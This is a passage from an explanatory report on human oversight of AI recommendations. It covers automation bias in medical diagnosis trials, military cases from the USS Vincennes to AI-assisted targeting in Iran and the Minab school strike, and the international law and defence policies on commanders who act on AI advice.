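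The result matters for any rule that relies on a doctor as a backup. Such a rule depends on her keeping her ability to work alone, but working with AI gives her less practice at it.

### Are two judgments better than one?

Besides catching errors, the person might know things that the AI does not, so that together they do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse in tasks that involved making a decision and better in tasks that involved creating something. According to MIT Sloan's summary, it also did better where people alone outperformed the AI.

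Vaccaro and colleagues test whether a person working with AI does better than either would alone. A radiologist who does better with software than without it still fails this test if the software alone would have done better. In that case, the radiologist's review, meant as a safeguard, could be making the patient's diagnosis worse.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the doctors could use a language model, and half had only the usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors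 who could consult it must have asked it the wrong questions or discounted much of its output, and either problem is almost the opposite of automation bias.

Later trials have been somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work on patient-care tasks. It also cites research suggesting larger gains when doctors have training in AI or when the software is part of a collaborative procedure. The Pakistani trial fits this pattern, since its trained doctors did very well with sound advice. But training may teach people to use a model more without making them much better at spotting its mistakes, which would raise their scores when the model is right and lower them when it is wrong.

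### When the AI is better than the doctor

The models in most of these experiments are now several generations old. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. It uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the hardest cases, 304 puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent against 47 percent.

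Dmytro Syzov's report for InternetUA (2026) points out that the doctors worked alone, while specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal. No specialists took part in the comparison. The cases were simulations, although Microsoft plans to test the system in Boston on consenting patients while they receive their usual care. Most of the system's accuracy comes from its language model, since GPT-5 on its own scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases. An earlier study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center included real emergency cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The gap was smaller on those cases, with an OpenAI model right or nearly right in 67 percent and physicians in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

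A gap as large as Microsoft's changes what an override is likely to do. Suppose that a doctor as good as those in the study works through 1,000 of the hard cases and then sees the AI's answers. Suppose also that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The numbers of cases in which only one of them is right are then

- doctor right, AI wrong: 1,000 × 0.36 × 0.17 ≈ 61
- AI right, doctor wrong: 1,000 × 0.83 × 0.64 ≈ 531

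If the doctor overrides the AI only in the 61 cases where she is right and it is wrong, accuracy rises from 83 to 89 percent. If she overrides it in half of those cases and in half of the 531 where it is right and she is wrong, accuracy falls to about 60 percent. If she always prefers her own answer, accuracy falls to 36 percent. Her overrides lower accuracy unless she is almost nine times as likely to override the AI in the 61 cases as in the 531. For the emergency cases, the ratio is between four and five. Both ratios are higher if the doctor and the AI tend to find the same cases hard, which is likely.

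So the right to override is valuable only if the doctor can tell which of her disagreements to trust. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) cites research showing that people struggle to judge the limits of their own knowledge and therefore choose badly when to rely on an AI. But the calculation leaves out what the doctor may know that the AI does not. In the simulation, both worked from a written case. On a ward, she may notice that the patient is confused, or learn from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets a week ago. An override based on that sort of fact is much more likely to be right than one based on a second look at the same scan.

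### Should a tool have to be better than people?

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues proposed a standard that would rule out using many AI advisers in hospitals and command posts. They start from what they call the control problem, which is that the more reliable a system becomes, the harder it is for a supervisor to stay engaged enough to step in when it fails. Drawing on decades of research in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control, they argue that the problem affects experts as well as novices and that training does little to reduce it.

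A decision tool is dangerous when it works well enough that people stop checking it but still makes errors they need to catch. An unreliable system causes less trouble because people keep watching it, and a system that hardly ever fails causes little trouble because there is almost nothing to catch. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that institutions should not use a decision tool for high-stakes or safety-critical work unless it is significantly better than people at that work.

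They allow some exceptions. A weaker tool may be useful if it has information that people lack or can process far more information than they can, as when a program uses large databases to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. They urge great caution even here, because the control problem returns as the tool improves. An institution can also automate only the parts of a decision that software does almost perfectly and leave the rest to people, so that they have real work to do and nobody has to sit and watch a machine.

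Their example is New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which handles about two million claims a year and accepts roughly 96 percent of them. The scheme planned software that could approve simple claims but never decline one, and would pass complicated claims to staff. A mistaken approval costs the scheme some money, but the software can't wrongly refuse anyone. This approach is hard to copy in the radiologist's case because a false alarm and a false all-clear are both dangerous, so the software can't safely make either decision alone.

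Zerilli and colleagues say that people do not become complacent about systems that are plainly unreliable. Yet in more recent experiments, the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the doctors in Pakistan followed advice that was wrong in half of their cases. Complacency seems to depend on how reliable people believe a system to be. A pilot may soon find out that an instrument is faulty, but a doctor reading one scan after another may get no such warning.

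The other complication is the standard itself. Zerilli and colleagues treat "better than human" as roughly the same as "near perfect", but Microsoft's system would meet only the first standard, since it was far better than the doctors and still wrong in about one hard case in six. A hospital that followed its advice would get more diagnoses right than one that relied on generalists alone, but many patients would still receive a wrong diagnosis, and the hospital could not rely on the supervising doctor to notice.

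### Attention, time, skill and information

A radiologist can miss an error in AI advice because she is not concentrating, has too little time, lacks the skill to see it or does not have the facts she needs. These causes need different remedies, and researchers have tested some remedies much more than others.

Attention is the most studied of them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events on a quiet display for much more than half an hour. Complacency also tends to be worse when people have other tasks to do at the same time. This is a good reason to limit a radiologist's workload, though it doesn't show how much a particular limit would reduce errors. Adding a second person may not help, because people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort. Zerilli and colleagues think planting deliberate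 errors among the real cases is a promising way to keep people alert, but they want more research before anyone makes it a rule.

Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, though later reviewers did not consider the result conclusive. If it holds, assigning responsibility in advance could improve how well people check AI advice, as well as settling who must explain a mistake. But accountability can only help with errors that the person is able to catch.

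Requiring people to decide before seeing the advice also changes their behaviour, though not always for the better. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right, so the rule didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. Agreeing less often should prevent some errors when the AI is less accurate than the person, but it would probably cause more than it prevented if the AI were as far ahead as it was in Microsoft's study. Recording an answer first did not make the radiologists take longer over the task.

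Lack of time is a more obvious problem for a radiologist with ninety seconds per scan or a commander with ten minutes. But the doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the flawed advice still misled them. More time helps if people can use it to check the advice, for example by calling a colleague or taking another image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so a rule that allows ten extra minutes but provides no second source may achieve very little.

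The most experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, so skill clearly makes a difference. That skill comes from years of reading images, and a course on AI can't replace it. In the Pakistan trial, bad advice still misled some doctors after a 20-hour course, but we can't tell whether they would have done worse without the course because all of them had taken it. Regular practice without the software might prevent the decline that Budzyń and colleagues observed. Partly for this reason, Zerilli and colleagues recommend passing tasks back and forth between person and machine, but only where the two are about equally good at them.

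The commander's main problem is a lack of information. Even if he were rested, experienced and in no hurry, he might not know how far to trust a score of 87 percent. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, the human has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's answers to accept. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are the usual remedy, but they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

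It has worked better, in at least one trial, to tell people how reliable the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

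The light showed the doctors where to look harder, so it directed their attention as well as giving them information. Its ratings were the average of three other language models' assessments, so machines had done part of the checking. If all three models share the first one's mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has even less reason to doubt it.

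## What happened when armed forces relied on machine recommendations?

Unlike researchers who plant errors in medical advice, armed forces seldom know afterwards which decisions were wrong and why. Their mistakes come to light when the wrong people die, and much of the evidence about who knew what stays secret. In the oldest well-documented case, the machine made no error.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

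On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and shows them to the crew. Aegis did not recommend that Captain Will Rogers fire, and its data were correct. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew told Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gathering speed. One operator had seen a military code, probably because he had left his equipment set to the range of the airport, where a military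 aircraft stood on the ground.

Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing a gun battle at the same time. The facts he needed were on the ship, but the large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so someone had to read it off a smaller display several times in a row to see that the aircraft was climbing. A sailor looked for the flight in a list of commercial departures and missed it. The crew radioed warnings and got no answer, perhaps because the airline pilots did not realise that the calls were for them. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was no threat.

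The rules of engagement let Rogers fire in self-defence at an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to attack. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors, so captains in the Gulf knew the danger of waiting. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted within the rules on the information his crew gave him. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

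Rogers would have done better to trust the machine, so automation bias does not explain this case. A rule requiring a second person to confirm the decision might not have saved the airliner, since several people were repeating the same mistake. A more useful rule would have required someone to read the altitude from the system twice before firing, which takes a few seconds.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

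Patriot is a ground-based missile system that classifies what its radar detects. In one mode the crew must approve each launch, and in another the system fires unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

On 23 March, an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their equipment signalled the aircraft to identify itself but got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They also had little access to wider information about which aircraft were in the air, because the battery's communications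 equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The investigators found that those rules gave friendly aircraft too little protection and that the classification criteria were too broad. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. If the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

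The second loss came on 2 April, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. This time the system had misidentified a friendly jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution while the battery was in automatic mode, and the system fired. The soldiers believed the system needed their approval to fire, but it could fire unless they stopped it.

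In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That trust made sense in the war the designers expected, where many missiles would arrive at once. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system recognised all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew who had heard only that the system errs once in 10,000 flights would trust those warnings far too much.

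### Lavender and the Gospel

Patriot crews judged one radar track at a time, but the Israeli army has used software in Gaza that helps to produce targets in bulk. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army's new targeting machinery had generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas officers had once found 50 a year. Another system, Lavender, deals with people, though its exact role is disputed.

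Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli army replied that month. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, summarizes both accounts, and the table adds some details from the original report and the Israeli army's reply.

| Point | Abraham's sources | The Israeli army |
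|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Marks people as suspected militants; officers treated its output almost as an order | Cross-references intelligence in a database; it is not a list of people to attack |
| Size of the list | Up to 37,000 people | Calls the reported figures baseless |
| Review of each target | About 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man | Analysts must verify each target independently |
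| Error rate | About 10 percent | Calls the reported figures baseless |
| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, early in the war | Commanders assess each strike and do not attack if civilian harm would be excessive |

Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that a person approved each strike. They disagree about whether the approval amounted to anything.

If Abraham's sources are right, the army could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours of work, and about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking that a target was a man would have caught very few of the errors, because most of the people wrongly marked would also have been men. If the army is right, an analyst had separate evidence for every name, and it is fair to hold him responsible for how he judged it.

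The Cove argues that an army receiving recommendations on this scale needs a written procedure for how people exercise their authority over them, whether the review took 20 seconds or 200. That is true of the institution, but the exact figures matter a great deal for the individual officer, because they determine what he could have found out before approving a strike. Only the army's records could establish those figures, and it has not published them.

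The Cove also cites Peter Layton, who wrote for the defence institute RUSI in 2025 that such software changes how its users think, and that it favours what can be counted, and easy targets over hard ones. If so, the choice of which names to put forward introduces part of the bias before anyone reviews them.

### One target every 86 seconds

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside it. Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets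 directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and the average over the 38 days was roughly one every four minutes. These intervals don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because several teams may have worked in parallel. At 1,000 targets a day, five teams would have had about seven minutes for each target, and fifty teams about 72 minutes. The Pentagon has not said how many teams there were.

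Much of the work also came earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets in Iran, compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers would normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites reports that officials also added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war.

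So the average review may have taken much longer than 86 seconds, but many decisions could still have been hurried. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target package is "exceedingly small", but he gave no number.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The benefit to American aircrews is clearer. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI cut the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Such warnings need much less checking than targets do, because a pilot who turns away from a threat that isn't there loses only a little time.

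### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials have counted at least 175 dead. The missile struck about an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Planners had therefore almost certainly chosen the target before the war, so the pace of that day's strikes does little to explain their choice.

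The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and satellite images later showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

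Officers could have checked the agency's data. When the data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify them against fresh imagery, and Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what they receive. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times. An analyst reported changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected, The Decoder reports. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

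Blame depends on which of those last two accounts is right. A reviewer with only an old file and no newer image to compare it with had little reason to suspect there was a school, but an official who knew the intelligence was years out of date and let it through anyway chose to take the risk.

Whether AI contributed is still contested. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. By September, Pentagon investigators had reportedly named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and old images (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because people put the wrong label in the database years earlier, and software that draws on the database can quickly carry such a label into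 a strike plan, in a format that makes it look freshly checked. No public account includes what Maven displayed about this building, so nobody outside the inquiry can tell how much the software added to the error.

The companies have said little that would help resolve the dispute. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei's first point is about who had authority, but the dispute is about what that person knew about the building.

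Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. AI might have caught this mistake if someone had set it to compare old satellite images with new ones, which software does well. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers could have requested such a comparison, but the sources did not know whether anyone had.

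### Who answered for the result

After the Vincennes inquiry, Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for one officer, who had coordinated the ship's air defence. The Pentagon's leaders decided against it, and the Navy later decorated Rogers for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, settling a case that Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice.

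The Patriot reports attributed the losses to problems in software, rules, training and communications, most of which the crews did not control. No one from the crews or from Raytheon, which made the system, stood trial for either loss. Israel has published no inquiry into how its officers used Lavender or the Gospel.

These outcomes only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone. The official account of the Vincennes blamed the crew's mistakes, but the crew was not punished. The government paid, and nobody who designed the displays or wrote the rules had to defend their choices in public.

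An older case, which involved no AI, went differently. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, had to explain the failure to Congress, and the following year the agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, all of whom had supplied or supervised the information rather than flown the mission. The New York Times compared the bombing with Minab, where the error also seems to have begun in an intelligence agency's files.

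Whether anyone will be held responsible for Minab in the same way depends on an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. It assigned the review to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted nothing published before the 3 November elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

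Central Command has tightened its procedures without waiting for publication and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, although the military has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. More checking by software could bring up a forgotten note like the one from 2019, but it would not help with warnings that officials read and ignored.

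The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. It is not public whether they also questioned the people who maintained the database or the contractors who built the software that used it. Bereaved families have taken their case to a civil court in Tehran, which held its first hearing at the end of November, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. The court can hear what the families lost, but the evidence about who approved the target, and what information they had, is in Washington.

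## What rules apply to a commander who acts on an AI recommendation?

No treaty deals specifically with AI advice. An investigator examining the Minab strike, or an attack on someone Lavender had marked, would have to apply rules that governments wrote for commanders who got their information from other people. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Britain and Australia are parties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds all states.

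### Before the attack

Under the rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. If there is doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, Article 52 of the Protocol requires forces to presume that it is civilian.

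In the earlier example, the commander's AI system labels a building an enemy command post with a score of 87 percent. If the building looks like an ordinary house, the presumption is against attacking it, and he has to decide whether the score and everything else he knows are enough to overcome that presumption. The Protocol sets no percentage for this. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that a similar presumption about people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains. That standard helps the commander very little, because he doesn't know how often a score of 87 percent is right.

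Proportionality limits attacks on genuine military objectives. The commander must not attack if he should expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A system that only identifies the building helps him judge the advantage but not the harm to civilians. If the system mislabels the building, he will misjudge both, because there is no military advantage and the people he took for enemy staff are civilians. Even if he weighs the two carefully, he may kill only people he had no right to attack.

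The precautions in Article 57 require anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. With ten minutes, the commander can ask a drone operator to look at the building, but he can't send someone to watch it for a day.

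The duty also falls on planners, who often have much more time. At Minab, checking the target against recent images was far more feasible for the planners than for whoever released the missile. The law is less clear when a headquarters creates the time pressure itself, for example by demanding more strikes per day than its staff can verify. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, which is the best legal basis for holding the headquarters responsible for the pace it sets.

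### What a reasonable commander would have believed

The reasonable commander test comes partly from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. In 1944 he ordered his troops to destroy homes and other property across northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, which they did not do. An American tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948 that the destruction had been unnecessary but acquitted him on that charge, because he could honestly have thought it necessary on the information he had. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

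A commander's belief must sometimes be reasonable as well as honest. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal assessed proportionality from the position of a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who never looked at a drone feed open on the next screen would probably fail this test.

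Whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's recommendation depends mostly on what the commander knows about the system. If his army tested it on buildings in similar terrain, told him the error rate and had no reports of trouble, he is in much the same position as an officer with a usually reliable informant. If nobody has told him what the system's score means, he is aware that he doesn't know, and a reasonable commander would look for other evidence. Instructions to trust the system, like those the US Army gave its Patriot crews, make a commander's reliance more reasonable. They also make it more important to ask why his superiors issued them.

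### When a mistake becomes a crime

An unlawful attack is not necessarily a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked that intent. A commander who sincerely believed he was attacking a command post did not intend to attack civilians. The tribunal in Galić's case accepted recklessness as well as intent but ruled out negligence. Recklessness would probably not be enough at the International Criminal Court.

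In October 2015, a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew mistook it for a nearby building that the Taliban had taken. In 2016, US Central Command found that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges.

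The commander's position would vary in the same way. Suppose the building is in fact a working clinic, with no fighters using it.

| What the commander did | Was the attack lawful? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked an independent source, which also indicated a command post | Probably | No |
| Had time to check and did not | Probably not | Probably not, though he could face discipline |
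| Knew that the system often mistook clinics for command posts and approved anyway | No | Disputed, because he was reckless |
| Knew that it was a clinic | No | Yes |

A commander who follows a wrong recommendation in good faith usually belongs in one of the first two rows, so the family of someone killed in the clinic may find that no individual committed a crime. The state can still owe them compensation, because Article 91 makes it responsible for violations by members of its armed forces, whatever their state of mind. In the first row, however, there may be no violation to compensate.

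These rules work less well when a commander approves many recommendations at once. Suppose he approves 100 targets from a system that he knows is right 87 percent of the time. He can believe that each target is probably genuine while knowing that about 13 are not. Criminal courts normally judge one attack at a time, so they may treat each of the 13 as an honest mistake. The duty of precaution is easier to apply here. If a feasible check would have found half of the errors and he skipped it, he failed in that duty regardless of which targets were wrong.

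### The commander's superiors

Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions set out command responsibility. A superior is responsible for a subordinate's violation if the superior knew about it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. Commanders must also make sure their subordinates know their obligations under the Conventions and the Protocol.

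The doctrine of command responsibility applies to people, not software. A targeting system can't commit a violation, so a general isn't responsible for it in the way he is responsible for a captain, but he can be responsible for what his captains do with it. If his logs show that they approve each target in a few seconds, that information should make him expect unverified attacks, and he must act on it.

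Command responsibility is less likely to make a superior criminally liable when everyone was honestly mistaken, because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. A captain who believed the AI's recommendation may not have committed one. The captain's superior could still face discipline for tolerating bad procedures.

### Five policies on military AI

Governments have added their own policies. The US Department of Defense last reissued *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in January 2023. Britain has Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, and NATO adopted principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. Australia published its policy in March 2026.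 The Cove compared most of these policies and is the source for all the wordings below except the Declaration's.

| Policy | Main requirement | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Britain's JSP 936 | "Appropriate human oversight" | AI in defence generally |
| NATO principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | AI in defence generally |
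| Political Declaration | "Appropriate care" by relevant personnel | Military AI, including weapons that use it |
| Australia's 2026 policy | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | AI in defence generally |

Four of the five wordings rely on the word "appropriate". One reason to leave it open is that a crew defending a ship from missiles can't give each target the attention that a planner gives a building. But a commander can't tell from any of the five whether one glance at a drone feed is enough. The American phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

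Small differences in wording could matter after a bad strike. Judgment "over the use of force" concerns the decision to attack, whereas an armed force might claim it exercised oversight because someone monitored the system's general performance. The Declaration's "appropriate care" applies to developing and deploying a system, so it covers engineers and buyers as well as the commander. The Declaration also calls for training that helps users understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias.

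Forty-two states went further in September 2025 and jointly advocated "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but Australia did not join them. An article in The Cove argues against Australia adopting the phrase as a separate standard, mainly because Australian forces must work with American and British forces. Australian commanders already tend to follow whatever standard an ally has built into its targeting tool, and Australian doctrine doesn't yet tell them whether they should.

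### Does the American directive cover advice?

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems. Palantir's Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. A person approves the target, and a separate aircraft or ship attacks it. On a straightforward reading, the directive's design and testing requirements apply to a missile that can choose its own target, but not to software that recommends one to a headquarters.

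The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator, provided that the operator chooses which to engage. The directive therefore covers target-spotting software inside an armed drone but may not cover the same software in an office. Extending it to offices would have a limited effect, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from its most demanding step, a review by senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.

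AI advice is still regulated despite the gap in the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not specifically cover the use or testing of AI, but that traditional rules of engagement do constrain AI's use. The law of war also applies. However, there is no general requirement to show that officers can understand and question an AI targeting adviser's output before they start to depend on it.

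The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. Until it does, the 2023 version is the one to go by.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems. Its accountability section mainly covers censorship, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and it makes commanders answerable for protecting those liberties. It has no comparable passage on foreign civilians, only a general requirement that AI systems operate within applicable law.

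A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of updating the directive hastily. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

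### Vestner's proposal

Rules of engagement could cover AI advice without waiting for a new directive. Vestner, who proposes this in a Lieber Institute article, gives three reasons why the rules suit military AI. They already combine legal, political and military considerations, so ethical limits on a technology would fit among them. Officers can write different rules for different uses. The rules can also change during an operation, because an accompanying letter usually sets out which level of command may change which limits.

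He suggests several things that such rules could fix:

- **Zones and tasks.** The rules can confine a system to a geographical area or a list of permitted tasks. A commander might use it to find artillery in open country but not to identify people in a town.
- **Form of control.** A drafter can require direct, shared or supervisory control for particular situations, and explain how to carry it out. This matters most where a state has decided that AI may not make targeting decisions at all, or may not make them about people.
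- **Time checks and standing instructions.** The rules can set time limits, or tell the operator or the system in advance to engage or leave alone specific targets.
- **Referral upward.** The system can flag unexpected events, the operator may have to report them to a superior, and some decisions may be beyond the operator's authority altogether.
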